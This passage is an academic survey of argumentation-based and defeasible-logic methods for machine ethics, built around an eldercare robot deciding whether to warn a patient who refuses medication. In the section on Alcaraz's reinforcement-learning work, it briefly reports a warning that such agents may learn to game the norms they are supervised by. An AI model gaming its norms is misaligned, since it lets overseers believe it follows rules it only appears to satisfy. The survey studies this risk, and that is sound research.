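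The theorem would hold if a list were accepted only when every action in it beats or ties with all the later ones. A cycle would then have no valid list and no justified action, so the two sides of the theorem would agree. But the robot's program would still return an action, which the theorem would not cover. The framework is more useful here than the sort, because the designer can see from an empty extension that something is wrong. A cautious robot could check for an empty extension and notify its overseer.

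In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) describe a way to reach an answer when arguments attack each other in a cycle. They give each attack a weight and let the reasoner ignore attacks whose total weight stays within a fixed budget. In their example, a's attack on b weighs 2, b's attack on c weighs 1 and c's attack on a weighs 4, and the budget is 3. Ignoring only the attack on c makes {b, c} stable, while ignoring only the attack on b makes {a, b} stable. The budget therefore allows two answers where there was none, and the first requires ignoring less weight. The robot's clauses contain no weights, so an ethicist would have to supply them.

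The proof has another gap for pairs of actions that the principle does not rank. Suppose action x relieves a patient's isolation although she wants to be left alone, scoring +1 on avoiding non-interaction and −1 on autonomy. Action y leaves her alone, scoring 0 on avoiding non-interaction and +1 on autonomy. No clause covers the difference in either direction, so the 2019 system generates no principle rule and neither argument attacks the other. If x and y are the only candidates, a single extension contains both, and both are skeptically justified, even though the robot can do only one of them. The principle ranks every pair in A to D, so this gap did not affect the published examples, but it could affect the care of a patient who is lonely but values her privacy. A simple fix is to have actions that the principle cannot rank attack each other, as tied actions do.

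### Why the robot warned and did not charge

In the 2019 version, an explanation traces the attacks. Warning is justified in C because argument 2 is in the only extension, and argument 2 is in that extension because nothing attacks its assumption, v(warn). Liao and colleagues then express the vector in words, saying that the harm avoided outweighs the good forgone and the autonomy lost.

That last step does not match the robot's reasoning. The robot chose warning because no other action was preferable to it. The principle compares two actions on the same duty and never weighs the duties within one vector against each other. If another action prevented the same harm without intruding on the patient, it would be preferable to warning, and the robot would reject warning even though warning's vector was the same.

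The explanation for rejecting charging is closer to the actual decision. Argument 1 is not in the extension because argument 5 attacks it, and the robot accepts both premises of argument 5, u7 and v(warn). In words, avoiding harm by one degree, even with a loss of one degree of autonomy, is ethically preferable to staying ready by one degree. The duty to do good does not affect the comparison because the two actions are equal on it.

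Charging scores −1 on avoiding harm, but the explanation mentions only its benefit for readiness. A daughter who asks why the robot didn't go and charge would probably want to hear about the harm first.

The explanation also makes the decision sound more balanced than it was, as if one degree of harm avoided had been weighed against one degree of autonomy lost. Because u7 sets its bound for autonomy at −4, the lowest possible value, it would have ranked warning above charging however much autonomy was lost. The clause limits only losses on keeping commitments (at most 1), doing good (at most 2) and preventing immobility (none). Including these limits would make the explanation longer but would give a patient or an ethicist something definite to dispute.

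### Faithful explanations and moral reasons

In this framework, an argument is "justified" if it belongs to the required extensions, which depend on the duty scores and the clauses. If the decision tree wrongly scored warning at −1 instead of +1 on avoiding harm in C, notifying the overseer would beat every other action and be skeptically justified. The explanation would be complete and show no sign of the mistake. Where the equivalence result holds, it ensures that the arguments match the robot's ranking, but not that the ranking is morally right.

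The system could not represent an objection to the ranking. Liao and colleagues say that clauses, like vectors, are open to attack, but for simplicity their worked system treats only vectors as assumptions. A patient who thinks that u7 gives her autonomy too little protection therefore cannot argue this within the system. Liao and colleagues also leave linking the clauses to their training cases for later work. The robot would need that link to cite a similar case in an explanation.

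Liao and colleagues support their approach by citing a 1995 study of expert systems, which found that justifications changed users' attitudes more than other types of explanation did. They also claim that some people will always find a trace of deductive reasoning opaque, and that arguments may serve them better. This is plausible, but the arguments in their own system are also deductions. Neither version reports a test with patients, carers or anyone else, and no later study appears to have tested these explanations with users.

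A change in attitude would be weak evidence in any case. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They received moral advice with or without a supporting argument, and it influenced their judgments either way. The experiment did not involve a robot or an argumentation framework, but it suggests that people may accept a machine's verdict whatever the quality of its reasons. A better test would give carers a few of the robot's explanations, including one based on a wrong duty score, and count how many carers noticed the error.

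### Other agents that argue about ethics

In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) designed an agent whose arguments come from several stakeholders. In their example, a smart home detects that a teenager has smoked marijuana. The law provides an argument for alerting the police. The parents' norms support telling the parents but not the police, and the manufacturer's concern for its customers' privacy also counts against a report.

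These arguments produce two preferred extensions, one for alerting the police and one against. The agent chooses between them by ranking the values behind each, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. Each extension involves several values, so the result also depends on how the sets are compared. Under a "democratic" comparison, one set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. The agent then selects the extension for alerting the police. Under the "elitist" comparison, as the paper defines it, both extensions remain. The choice of comparison can therefore affect whether the house calls the police, a decision in which a family might reasonably want a say but which they would be unlikely to expect to depend on a technical setting.

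Baldi and colleagues use the same type of argumentation as the 2019 version for nearly the same problem, a care robot whose patient refuses medication. Their assumptions are ethical principles instead of duty vectors. Beneficence leads to giving the medicine, respect for autonomy leads to withholding it, and each conclusion attacks the other principle. This produces two stable extensions, and they deliberately leave the choice between them to a human. If the patient does not refuse, a single extension contains both principles.

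Baldi and colleagues then add weights, 7 for the risk to the patient's health and 9 for the strength of the refusal. Both attacks have a weight of 7, so they don't favour either option. The system slightly favours withholding the medicine only because that action has a weight of 9, compared with 7 for giving it. They avoid ranking the principles in advance, but comparing 9 with 7 assumes that a unit of reluctance matters as much as a unit of medical risk. The eldercare robot's clauses depend on a similar judgment, but ethicists' verdicts at least constrain it.

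Another home assistant has to decide whether to tell someone that their partner has secretly smoked a cigarette. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) bases the decision on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which permits an action only if principles that nobody could reasonably reject allow it. Each argument represents one person's reason, with a single number for its strength. The smoker's privacy has strength 3 and the other partner's interest in making informed choices has strength 2, so the assistant keeps the secret.

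Because contractualism does not add up different people's complaints, a hundred weak reasons would not outweigh the 3. Single numbers cannot form a cycle of strict preferences, which is an advantage over the robot's clauses. Equal numbers would still tie, which would leave the grounded extension without a verdict. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between these strengths and reasonable rejection is informal, and that people could exaggerate their numbers to win.

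An action rule predicts one duty vector for each action, without a probability. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) applies argumentation to whole policies, which specify what to do as events unfold, and to uncertain outcomes. An argument for one policy attacks another if, in hindsight from a possible outcome, choosing the other policy appears to have been a mistake. It may appear so because the other policy's outcome violated a moral theory and the first one's did not, or because the other policy had a greater expectation of violating it. Several moral theories can generate attacks, and a higher-priority theory can block an attack from a lower-priority one. For the eldercare robot, such a method could distinguish a warning that will probably persuade the patient from one that will probably make her more stubborn, whereas the matrix gives both a +1.

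*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses argumentation to supervise a learning agent rather than to select each action. The agent learns by trial and error, while advisers representing different stakeholders argue over whether a norm applies in the current context and whether the agent has broken it. Their judgment becomes part of the agent's feedback. Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts arguments and attacks from data, because writing them by hand limits how far the method can scale.

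This arrangement can handle larger and less predictable environments than a list of ten perceptions can, but it weakens the link between an explanation and an action. The advisers' arguments can explain why they counted an action as a violation, but not show that the trained agent avoided it for that reason. Alcaraz also warns that such agents may learn to game the norms. In the eldercare robot, by contrast, the arguments come from the same scores and clauses that rank the actions, so when warning wins in C, argument 5 identifies a comparison that the principle actually makes.

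## How the rules handle exceptions and unreliable perceptions

In situation C, the arguments for warning the patient depend on the perceptions that she has refused her medication and that the battery is full. If either perception is false, the robot may reason correctly about the wrong situation. An unreliable perception is one of three reasons the robot may not take the action a rule seems to recommend. The other two are that a change in the situation can alter the action's duty values, and that another action can outrank it even when its values are correct.

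### Three reasons for a different choice

Among the ten perceptions of the 2018 version, situations A and B differ only in "low battery". That difference adds one point to charging's value for staying ready and leaves seeking a task unchanged:

| Situation | Charge | Seek task | Charge minus seek task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (battery low) | (0, +2, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0, +1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, +3, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0) |
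| B (battery not low) | (0, +1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0, +1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, +2, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0) |

Clause u9 ranks charging above seeking a task only if charging is at least 3 points better on staying ready, so it applies in situation A but not in B. Liao and colleagues report that the robot charges in A and seeks a task in B, although the printed clauses produce a tie in A. The same principle is used in both situations, with only the duty value changed.

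Charging loses for a different reason in C, where warning ranks higher. The rule for charging still correctly predicts that charging would keep the robot ready and leave the patient without her medicine. If the robot rejects a perception, the rules that depend on it no longer apply. For example, the rule for charging in A may be right about robots with low batteries, but it is irrelevant if this robot's battery isn't low.

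The same behaviour can have different causes, each needing a different repair. If a family complains that the robot spends too much time on its charger, the ethicist may need to rescore charging or supply a new case so that the program learns a better clause, or a technician may need to replace the battery sensor.

### Why no rule is an exception to another

Tweety is both a penguin and a bird, so the rules about penguins and birds both apply to him, and a reasoner has to prefer one of them. Among the 2018 action rules, two rules for different situations can never both apply, because each rule lists all ten perceptions and any two situations differ in at least one. The six rules for a single situation have identical premises, so none is more specific than another.

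When a low battery raises charging from +1 to +2, the rule with +1 doesn't apply because one of its premises is false, so the rule with +2 doesn't override it. The default and exception rewritten from the decision tree have the structure of the Tweety example only because they leave out perceptions. The full rules are defeasible because another action may be better or a perception may be wrong.

This holds only while the list of perceptions is fixed. The rules for A have no condition for an abnormal battery signal, so they apply whether the signal is normal or abnormal. If a designer adds "battery abnormal" to the list, any new rule that contains it will be more specific than the corresponding old rule, and the two may conflict. The robot avoids the conflict if its program discards the old rules and generates new ones from the complete list.

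### An abnormal signal in 2018

The robot's existing software treats every perception as a fact. Liao and colleagues propose an extension in which "low battery" is an assumption, because it comes from observation. When the robot finds that the battery signal is abnormal, this defeasible rule applies:

battery abnormal ⇒ battery not low

Liao and colleagues call such a rule epistemic because it concerns what is true rather than what to do. The robot now has one argument that the battery is low and another that it isn't, so it could be in situation A or B. They assume that the new rule is superior to the observation. The robot therefore rejects "low battery", concludes that it is in B and generates the action rules for B, where seeking a task takes priority.

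The outcome depends on that assumed superiority. If the observation were superior, the robot would remain in A and charge. If neither were superior, the two arguments would defeat each other, as in the Nixon diamond. The duty values and clauses couldn't settle the conflict, because the robot consults them only after it has identified its situation.

The rule is also questionable because a faulty signal is normally a reason to ignore the reading, not to believe the opposite, since the battery could be at any level. But the robot can't treat the level as unknown, because when it builds a situation, it marks every perception it doesn't believe as false. Even without the rule, it would conclude "battery not low" once it stopped believing "low battery".

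Wrongly rejecting a low-battery reading is worse than wrongly accepting one, because the robot may shut down just when the patient needs it, whereas an unnecessary charge only takes some time.

### Contradictory readings in 2019

The 2019 example starts with a patient who has refused her medication and a battery that appears both low and full. The robot can give up three assumptions: "low battery", "fully charged" and "battery not abnormal". It also has three deductive rules:

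- battery not full ← low battery
- battery not low ← fully charged, battery not abnormal
- battery abnormal ←

The last rule has no premises, so its conclusion is a fact that no argument can attack. That fact defeats the assumption that the battery is not abnormal, and the only argument against "low battery" depends on that assumption. "Low battery" is therefore undefeated and defeats "fully charged", which puts the robot in situation D.

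Liao and colleagues describe the attacks among these arguments as acyclic, but the argument from the low reading and the argument from the full reading attack each other. The abnormality breaks this cycle, so their result is still correct and there is only one extension.

Without the battery fault, the robot could not decide between the two readings, and by the 2019 definition no situation would be justified. That wouldn't matter in this example, because the candidates would be C and D and the robot warns the patient in both. A robot that found the best action in every candidate situation could often act without resolving the contradiction. It would need to investigate further only when the best action differed between candidates, as it does between A and B.

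In D, warning scores 2 points higher than charging on avoiding harm, 2 lower on staying ready and 1 lower on autonomy. Clause u7 covers this difference and sets no limit on lost readiness, so the robot would warn the patient whether its battery was at 19% or 1%. At 1%, it might tell the patient that it will notify the overseer and then shut down before it could do so.

Seeking a task beats charging in C but ties with it in D, which needs an extra argument from charging against seeking a task under u9. That argument would matter only if the robot could neither warn nor notify.

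An abnormal battery leads the 2018 robot to reject "low battery", whereas in the 2019 version it protects "low battery" from attack. The robots have different evidence, since only the 2019 robot also has a reading of "fully charged", but neither version supports its rule with data about battery faults. The 2019 result is safer because some mistakes would do more harm than others.

In both examples, most perceptions also can't be challenged. "Refused" is treated as a fact, even though it depends on how the robot interprets a spoken reply and affects six duty values. If the robot mistakes "in a minute" for a refusal, no rule lets it doubt what it heard. A designer could add "reply unclear ⇒ not refused", but would have to anticipate that problem.

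### Degrees of confidence

The robot either accepts a perception or rejects it, so it can't treat a battery reading as probably right. Simply adding probabilities to the existing scores doesn't work well. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that it is in A and gives B the remaining 1%. If it averages the two matrices with those weights, charging scores 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.99 on staying ready. That is 2.99 points better than seeking a task, but u9 requires 3, so the robot would look for a task under u4 even though it is almost certain that its battery is low.

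The program learned its bounds from whole numbers, but averages fall between them. The robot could instead apply the clauses to each candidate situation separately and follow the more probable one, but it would then ignore what is at stake. For example, a 10% chance that a patient has collapsed is a good reason to check on her, even if she is probably asleep.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) uses a different kind of degree, which is how true a statement is. It translates social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules for a healthcare robot into fuzzy logic and illustrates the method with a case study of a dilemma. In such a system, a battery at 19% might count as low to degree 0.5 and one at 3% to degree 1, whereas the eldercare robot may treat them alike. Fuzzy degrees don't measure a sensor's reliability, however, so a broken sensor that reports 3% would still make "low battery"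 completely true.

### Actions with uncertain results

Even with perfect perceptions, the robot can't be sure what its actions will do. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, address this with a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. An agent imagines each way its choice could turn out and checks whether it could still defend the choice if that happened.

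A bad result doesn't show that a decision was bad. In Hansson's example, a person chooses between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii if it lands heads. Someone who tosses the coin and loses gets nothing, but can defend the decision because an even chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple. They could not have defended taking the apple. In the same way, a care robot could defend a warning that made a patient more stubborn if the warning had been likely to persuade her.

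In the program by Kolker and colleagues, each possible outcome of an action provides an argument that the action was acceptable. An argument for another action attacks this one if the other action turned out better by some moral theory and was also the better prospect beforehand. For each action, the program adds up the probabilities of the outcomes whose arguments are unattacked, and it chooses the action with the highest total.

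The test case is an imaginary library system. A student starts revising the night before an exam, and the system knows from other students' loans which book would help. If the system recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student uses it. The student's chance of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without it. There is also a 5% chance that the other students learn how the system used their data.

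The program's choice varied with the moral considerations:

- If only passing matters, it recommends the book, which raises the chance of passing from 30% to 54%.
- If discovery is as bad as passing is good, it still recommends the book.
- If discovery is five times as bad, it doesn't recommend the book.
- If discovery is immeasurably worse than failing, it again doesn't recommend the book.
- If passing is the only benefit but a rule forbids misusing the data, every outcome of recommending the book comes under attack. Withholding the recommendation wins with an acceptability of only 0.3, because the student will probably fail.

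These results confirm that the program applies the procedure, and they make it easy to check how its recommendations depend on the inputs. In the third test, recommending the book has an expected value of 0.54 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.29, compared with 0.30 for withholding it. If the chance of discovery were 4% instead of 5%, the program would recommend the book. Nobody can estimate a patient's reaction to a warning that precisely. The program also accepts verbal estimates, which are more realistic, but it then treats "probable" as 75%, plus or minus 12 percentage points.

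Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that their method ranks an "immeasurably" greater benefit first however unlikely it is, so an agent might give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday. They also assume that the facts are not in dispute and that someone has already listed the possible outcomes. Their method therefore wouldn't help the robot decide whether its battery is low, which is the problem epistemic rules address.

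### What happened earlier

The eldercare robot's only record of its past actions is perceptions such as "reminded", "warned" and "ignored warning". These can't show whether it has warned a patient once or five times today, although the fifth warning is surely a greater intrusion. Nor can they record a promise that the robot broke this morning, for which Ross would say it still owes the patient something. The robot also plans only its next action, so it can't choose to charge now to be ready to fetch medication in an hour.

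*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* extends hypothetical retrospection to whole sequences of actions. In its test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. A new supply will arrive in 200 minutes, and the program plans in ten-minute steps. At each step, Hal has a 60% chance of dying without insulin, while Carla's risk without hers is 10%. Under a theory that forbids stealing, a theft anywhere in the sequence counts, even if Hal replaces the insulin later.

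When Hal's and Carla's lives have equal priority, the program selects the plan in which Hal steals the insulin. If Carla's life comes first, he has to wait at home. The program also scores how open each plan is to objection by adding up the probabilities of the outcomes someone could object to, counting each outcome once for every objection to it. The theft scores 0.109 when only the two lives count and 0.237 when a ban on stealing has equal weight. If the ban instead allows theft with compensation, Hal leaves as much money as he can and the score falls to 0.147. The scores reflect the idea that a justified theft still wrongs Carla and that paying her partly makes up for it, which is close to Ross's view of a broken promise.

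The planner took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. The eldercare robot has 432 possible situations, so planning over twenty steps would involve up to 8,640 combinations. Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory required to grow exponentially and recommend the planner for small problems. For a care robot, it may be more practical to add a few perceptions, such as "warned more than twice today", and ask the ethicist to score them.

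### Exceptions nobody listed

A rule that bans vehicles from a park protects people on foot, but it also keeps out an ambulance. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, use this standard example to argue that an agent should give rules less weight in situations that the rule-makers didn't foresee. In their proposal, an agent scores each action by several ethical theories and takes a weighted average of the scores. Each theory's weight reflects how many people favour it, and the agent adjusts the weights to suit the circumstances.

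A robot can also give less weight to predictions about distant consequences. In the paper's main example, a small firefighting robot in a hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that may be irreplaceable because the country is under blockade. Saving the insulin seems to save more lives, but only if the blockade lasts, and the robot has neither the time nor the computing power to predict that well. It should therefore give much less weight to its utilitarian calculation about the insulin and follow a simple rule to help people in immediate danger.

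Szabo and Modgil prove that, for a broad class of averaging methods, adjusting the weights separately for each action can reverse a ranking that every theory shares. Suppose one theory scores actions x and y at 10 and 9, and another scores them at 2 and 1, so both rank x higher. If the theories have equal weight for y, its average is 5. But if the first theory's weight for x falls to 0.1 because its prediction for x is unreliable, the average for x is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and y wins. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and regard it as a reason to take context seriously. A patient might still object that the robot had chosen the action that every theory ranked lower.

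A robot can make such adjustments only if it notices that something is unusual. Suppose the patient refuses her tablets because her pharmacist has just phoned to say the batch is contaminated. If the robot's battery is full, its perceptions are the same as in any other case of situation C, so it warns her. Its best protection against this mistake is the next step, when it notifies an overseer who can ask her why she refused.

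## Other defeasible logics for duties

A patient who refuses her tablets because the batch is contaminated is an exception to the eldercare robot's usual reasons for warning her. For the robot to handle this exception, a designer would have to add a perception and the ethicist would have to score new examples. In most other defeasible logics for ethics, the designer could add one rule for the exception, because the rules state directly what someone ought to do and a ranking settles conflicts between them.

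Three such rules are enough to express situation C, in which the patient has refused her medication and the battery is full:

- Harm rule: medication refused ⇒ the robot ought to warn the patient
- Autonomy rule: medication refused ⇒ the robot ought not to warn the patient
- Task rule: ⇒ the robot ought to seek a task

The task rule has no premises, so it applies in every situation. The rules reproduce the robot's choice in C only if the harm rule outranks the other two. They contain no numbers, so they don't record how much harm a warning may prevent or how much it intrudes on the patient's autonomy.

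### Defeasible logic

"Defeasible logic" is also the name of a particular family of formal systems. *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, which Dennis and Perea del Olmo presented at a 2021 workshop on computational machine ethics, extends one of these systems to cover obligations. The system contains facts, strict rules and defeasible rules. It also contains defeaters, which can block a conclusion but cannot establish one, and a superiority relation, which ranks some rules above others. In the paper's example about a whale called Charly, a strict rule makes him a mammal, a defeasible rule places mammals on dry land, and a defeater opposes that conclusion for whales.

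If the defeater outranks the defeasible rule, we cannot conclude that Charly lives on land or that he lives elsewhere. We could conclude that he lives elsewhere only if the designer wrote the sentence about whales as a defeasible rule.

The designer faces the same choice with duties. If the autonomy rule outranked the harm rule, the robot would be obliged not to warn the patient. If the designer wrote the autonomy rule as a defeater instead, the robot would have no obligation to warn her but could still do so.

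To prove a conclusion defeasibly, the program works as follows:

1. If the conclusion is a fact, or follows from facts by strict rules alone, accept it.
2. Otherwise, find a strict or defeasible rule that supports the conclusion and whose premises it has already proved.
3. Check that the opposite conclusion is not certain.
4. For every rule against the conclusion, including defeaters, either show that one of its premises cannot be proved or find an applicable rule for the conclusion that is superior to it.

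An obligation such as "the robot ought to warn" conflicts with both "it is not the case that the robot ought to warn" and "the robot ought not to warn". Dennis and Perea del Olmo added a check for the second conflict to step 4, so that the program should never derive both an obligation to do something and an obligation not to do it. They left a formal proof of this for later.

In situation C, the refusal is a fact, so the harm rule supports the obligation to warn. The autonomy rule also applies and opposes that obligation, but the harm rule is superior, which completes the proof. If the designer had left the two rules unranked, each would block the other and the robot would have no obligation either way.

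"Ought to warn" and "ought to seek a task" are not opposites, so the program derives both, although the robot can do only one thing at a time. The designer has to add a rule such as "ought to warn ⇒ ought not to seek a task" and rank it above the task rule. With six actions there are 15 pairs, and any pair may need a similar rule. The eldercare robot doesn't need these extra rules because its principle compares every pair of actions in the same way.

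### Two case studies

Dennis and Perea del Olmo wrote their system in the logic programming language Prolog and tried it on two cases. In the first, people ought to get vaccinated against Covid-19 and wear a face mask, and anyone unvaccinated ought not to go to work or the pub. Separate rules lift the duty to get vaccinated for people with a medical reason against it, the duty to wear a mask for people with an exemption, and the duty to stay away from work for key workers.

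Neither Ms C nor Ms L is vaccinated, but Ms C is a key worker with a medical reason not to have the vaccine. The program concludes that both women should wear masks and stay out of the pub, and that Ms L should also get vaccinated and stay away from work.

Each exception has its own rule, so the main rules stay short and a designer can add an exception without rewriting them. Dennis and Perea del Olmo argue that this makes the rules easier to understand for the people they affect, especially when guidance changes quickly. That is likely, but they did not test it with readers.

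The second case comes from the literature on medical ethics. Mrs A, aged 88, has severe anaemia, possibly from stomach bleeding that could kill her. She refuses further examination and treatment. Her anaemia may also have impaired her judgment, and the rules discount a refusal from a patient who is not in her right mind. The program gave these results for three versions of the case:

- With no information about consent, the doctor ought to obtain consent, examine her, treat her and consult her next of kin.
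- If she refuses, the program makes the same four recommendations.
- If she refuses and has a living will, which counts as evidence of a sound mind, the program recommends nothing.

The second result does not follow from the printed proof conditions. Mrs A's refusal is a fact in the system, and no defeasible rule can overturn a fact, so her refusal should block treatment and leave only the recommendation to consult her next of kin. The program may handle facts differently from the printed definition. A designer could repair the encoding by adding a defeasible rule, "patient says no ⇒ patient refuses", and ranking the rule about impaired judgment above it.

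The third result is correct but could mislead a doctor. Mrs A's refusal works as a defeater, so it removes the obligation to treat her without creating an obligation to leave her alone. A doctor who sees an empty list of recommendations cannot tell whether the patient has validly refused or the program has no relevant rules.

### Why sequences are difficult

In the first version of Mrs A's case, the program recommends both obtaining consent and examining her, but it doesn't put consent first or make the examination depend on her answer. Dennis and Perea del Olmo considered adding "consent given" to the premises of the rule for examining her. They would then have needed another rule to create a duty to ask for consent whenever a doctor suspects bleeding. They thought this misrepresented the medical reasoning, in which the duty to ask arises because the patient needs an examination.

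Dennis and Perea del Olmo met a related problem with vaccine passports. If a government ought to enable international travel, and vaccine passports would enable it, the logic still cannot derive an obligation to introduce the passports. They suggest that it should at least allow inferences from an obligation to reach a goal to an obligation to do whatever brings the goal about.

That inference would be too strong without further limits. A nurse ought to see that a patient gets her medicine, and hiding it in her food would achieve this, but it does not follow that the nurse ought to hide it. The logic would need a way to compare means to the same goal, including the duties each violates.

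In *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, Claßen and Delgrande attach obligations to whole courses of action and rank possible futures by how well they meet those obligations. Their rules can state what people ought to do when they neglect another duty. For example, people who are not going to help a neighbour should not tell the neighbour that they will.

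### Horty's default theories

In his 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*, the philosopher John Horty treats a reason for acting as the premise of a default rule. A person's drowning, for instance, is a reason to rescue them. His method evaluates a whole set of rules at once, rather than building a proof one conclusion at a time. It takes a set that a reasoner might accept, which Horty calls a scenario, and checks whether the reasoner would have good grounds for accepting exactly that set.

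Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, use his theory to guide a simulated agent that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. If someone is standing on the bridge, the agent should wait so that it doesn't push them into the water. If someone is drowning, it should rescue them. Sometimes both are true, and the agent can reach the drowning person only by crossing the occupied bridge.

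The theory starts from background information, which here consists of the two facts and the statement that the agent cannot both wait and rescue. Given this information and a scenario, a rule can have four properties:

- It is triggered if its premise follows from the background and the conclusions of the accepted rules.
- It is conflicted if the background and those conclusions imply that its own conclusion is false.
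- It is defeated if a triggered rule with higher priority has a conclusion that is incompatible with its own.
- It is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is proper if the accepted rules are exactly the binding ones. With two rules, there are four scenarios to check. Baum and colleagues rank rescuing above waiting, which gives these results:

| Accepted rules | Binding rules | Proper? |
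|---|---|---|
| None | Rescue | No |
| Wait | None | No |
| Rescue | Rescue | Yes |
| Wait and rescue | None | No |

If the agent accepts only the waiting rule, the rescue rule is conflicted. But the rescue rule is still triggered and has higher priority, so it defeats the waiting rule. No binding rule is left, so the scenario is not proper. If the agent accepts both rules, their conclusions together contradict the background, which makes both rules conflicted. Only the scenario with the rescue rule alone is proper, so the agent ought to rescue the drowning person.

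Without the ranking, neither rule defeats the other, and there are two proper scenarios, one for waiting and one for rescuing. On the interpretation Baum and colleagues adopt, the agent then ought to wait or rescue, and doing either satisfies this obligation.

Situation C works the same way. The background contains the refusal and the fact that the robot cannot warn the patient and seek a task at the same time. The harm rule ranks above the other two, so the only proper scenario contains the harm rule alone, and the robot ought to warn the patient. Because the background lists the incompatible actions, the designer doesn't need the extra rule for each pair that defeasible logic requires.

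Horty's definition has an odd consequence if the harm rule outranks the task rule but is not ranked against the autonomy rule. One proper scenario then contains only the harm rule, and the other only the autonomy rule. In the second scenario, the robot ought not to warn the patient, and it may look for a task but has no obligation to. The harm rule still defeats the task rule, because a defeater only has to be triggered, not accepted by the reasoner.

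### Agents that learn reasons from corrections

The delivery agent uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward. Baum and colleagues use the agent's reasons to limit which actions it may choose, rather than trying to express morality as part of the reward.

At each step, the program identifies the morally relevant facts and checks which obligations conflict, meaning that no single next action could serve them all. It then computes the proper scenarios, picks one at random if there are several, and removes every action that does not fit the obligations in that scenario. The reinforcement learner chooses from the remaining actions.

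The agent starts without any moral rules. When it does something wrong, a "moral judge" names the obligation it should have followed and the reason for it. Suppose the agent has learned both rules for the bridge but has not ranked them, and it waits while somebody drowns. The judge says it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. From then on, the agent ranks the rule for rescuing above the rule for waiting.

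Giving feedback in this form is easier for most people than scoring seven duties, but one correction can change the ranking of rules more than the judge intended. The update ranks the corrected rule above every rule the agent had chosen in that scenario, even those unrelated to the mistake. If a care robot had accepted one rule to leave the patient alone and another to speak quietly, and a judge then told it to warn her, the update would rank warning above both. A later correction in the opposite direction could make the order contradictory. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback for future research.

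They did not test their design. Dargasz (2025) built a version and tested it in small grid worlds with one or more bridges, as reported in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University. Separate neural networks learned to deliver the package, to rescue people and to estimate the risk of pushing someone off a bridge. The judge was a fixed program that ranked rescuing people above not pushing anyone off a bridge. After 100 episodes of its feedback, the agent had learned both reasons and their ranking.

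Dargasz also trained a comparison agent on a single reward that combined delivering, rescuing and not pushing. A published algorithm determined how heavily the moral parts had to count for the best policy to put them first. Each row of the table covers 1,000 test episodes, and both agents delivered every package:

| Test | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | People pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
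| Reason-based agent | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Reward-trained agent | 874 | 874 | 0 |
| Reason-based agent, always starting in a conflict, 10% chance of drowning at each step | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
| The same with a 30% chance of drowning | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |

The reason-based agent pushed someone in 44 episodes, the same number in which it detected a conflict between its obligations, so it did what the judge had taught it. But the reward-trained agent did better on the same map because it had learned to wait one step for the bridge to clear, which still left enough time for the rescue.

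The conflicts arose partly from how the reason-based agent represents a rescue. Its rescue network returns a single action, the next step of the quickest route it has learned, and the agent treats any obligation that forbids this step as conflicting with the rescue. If the rescue duty were instead to reach the person in time, waiting one step would have satisfied both duties. A ranking can't correct this, because the agent consults it only after classifying the situation as a conflict.

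The reward-trained agent's success depended on the particular map. It had learned where a person walking along the shore would fall in and waited there. Dargasz argues that reasons carry over better to new situations because they do not depend on such details. In the last two tests, where a collision had an even chance of pushing someone into the water, the reason-based agent kept the same order of reasons. But keeping the order is an advantage only while the order is right. With a 30% chance of drowning at each step, the agent pushed more people than it rescued. Dargasz defends the order on the assumption that the judge does not know these probabilities, but acknowledges that such results could give the judge grounds to reconsider it.

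Other tests examined the agent's reasoning separately from its behaviour. In one, Dargasz trained the agent on a map where a person permanently blocked the left bridge, then moved that person to the right bridge. The agent pushed the person in 438 of 1,000 episodes without detecting any conflict. It still had the rule against pushing, but the network that estimated the risk had never been trained with anyone on the right bridge. Retraining only that network stopped the pushing, but the agent then delivered the package in just 586 episodes because it kept trying to take the blocked route. After Dargasz retrained the delivery network as well, the agent delivered every package and pushed nobody.

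The judge and the agent also applied the same rule differently. The judge expected the agent to stay off a bridge while anyone was on it, whereas the agent had learned only to avoid actions that would push someone. When two people were in the water, the judge expected the agent to rescue the one who had fallen in first, but the agent went to the nearest. A person acting as judge would probably have similar misunderstandings with the agent, and correcting the ranking of the rules would not resolve them.

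### Formal Raising

Both of the previous systems rank rules that can block each other. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) instead ranks ethical properties and compares actions by which properties they violate. More broadly, Drechsler and Plump propose that developers use such properties throughout an AI system's training, the way parents teach values while a child is still learning. So far, they have built a short program that chooses between actions.

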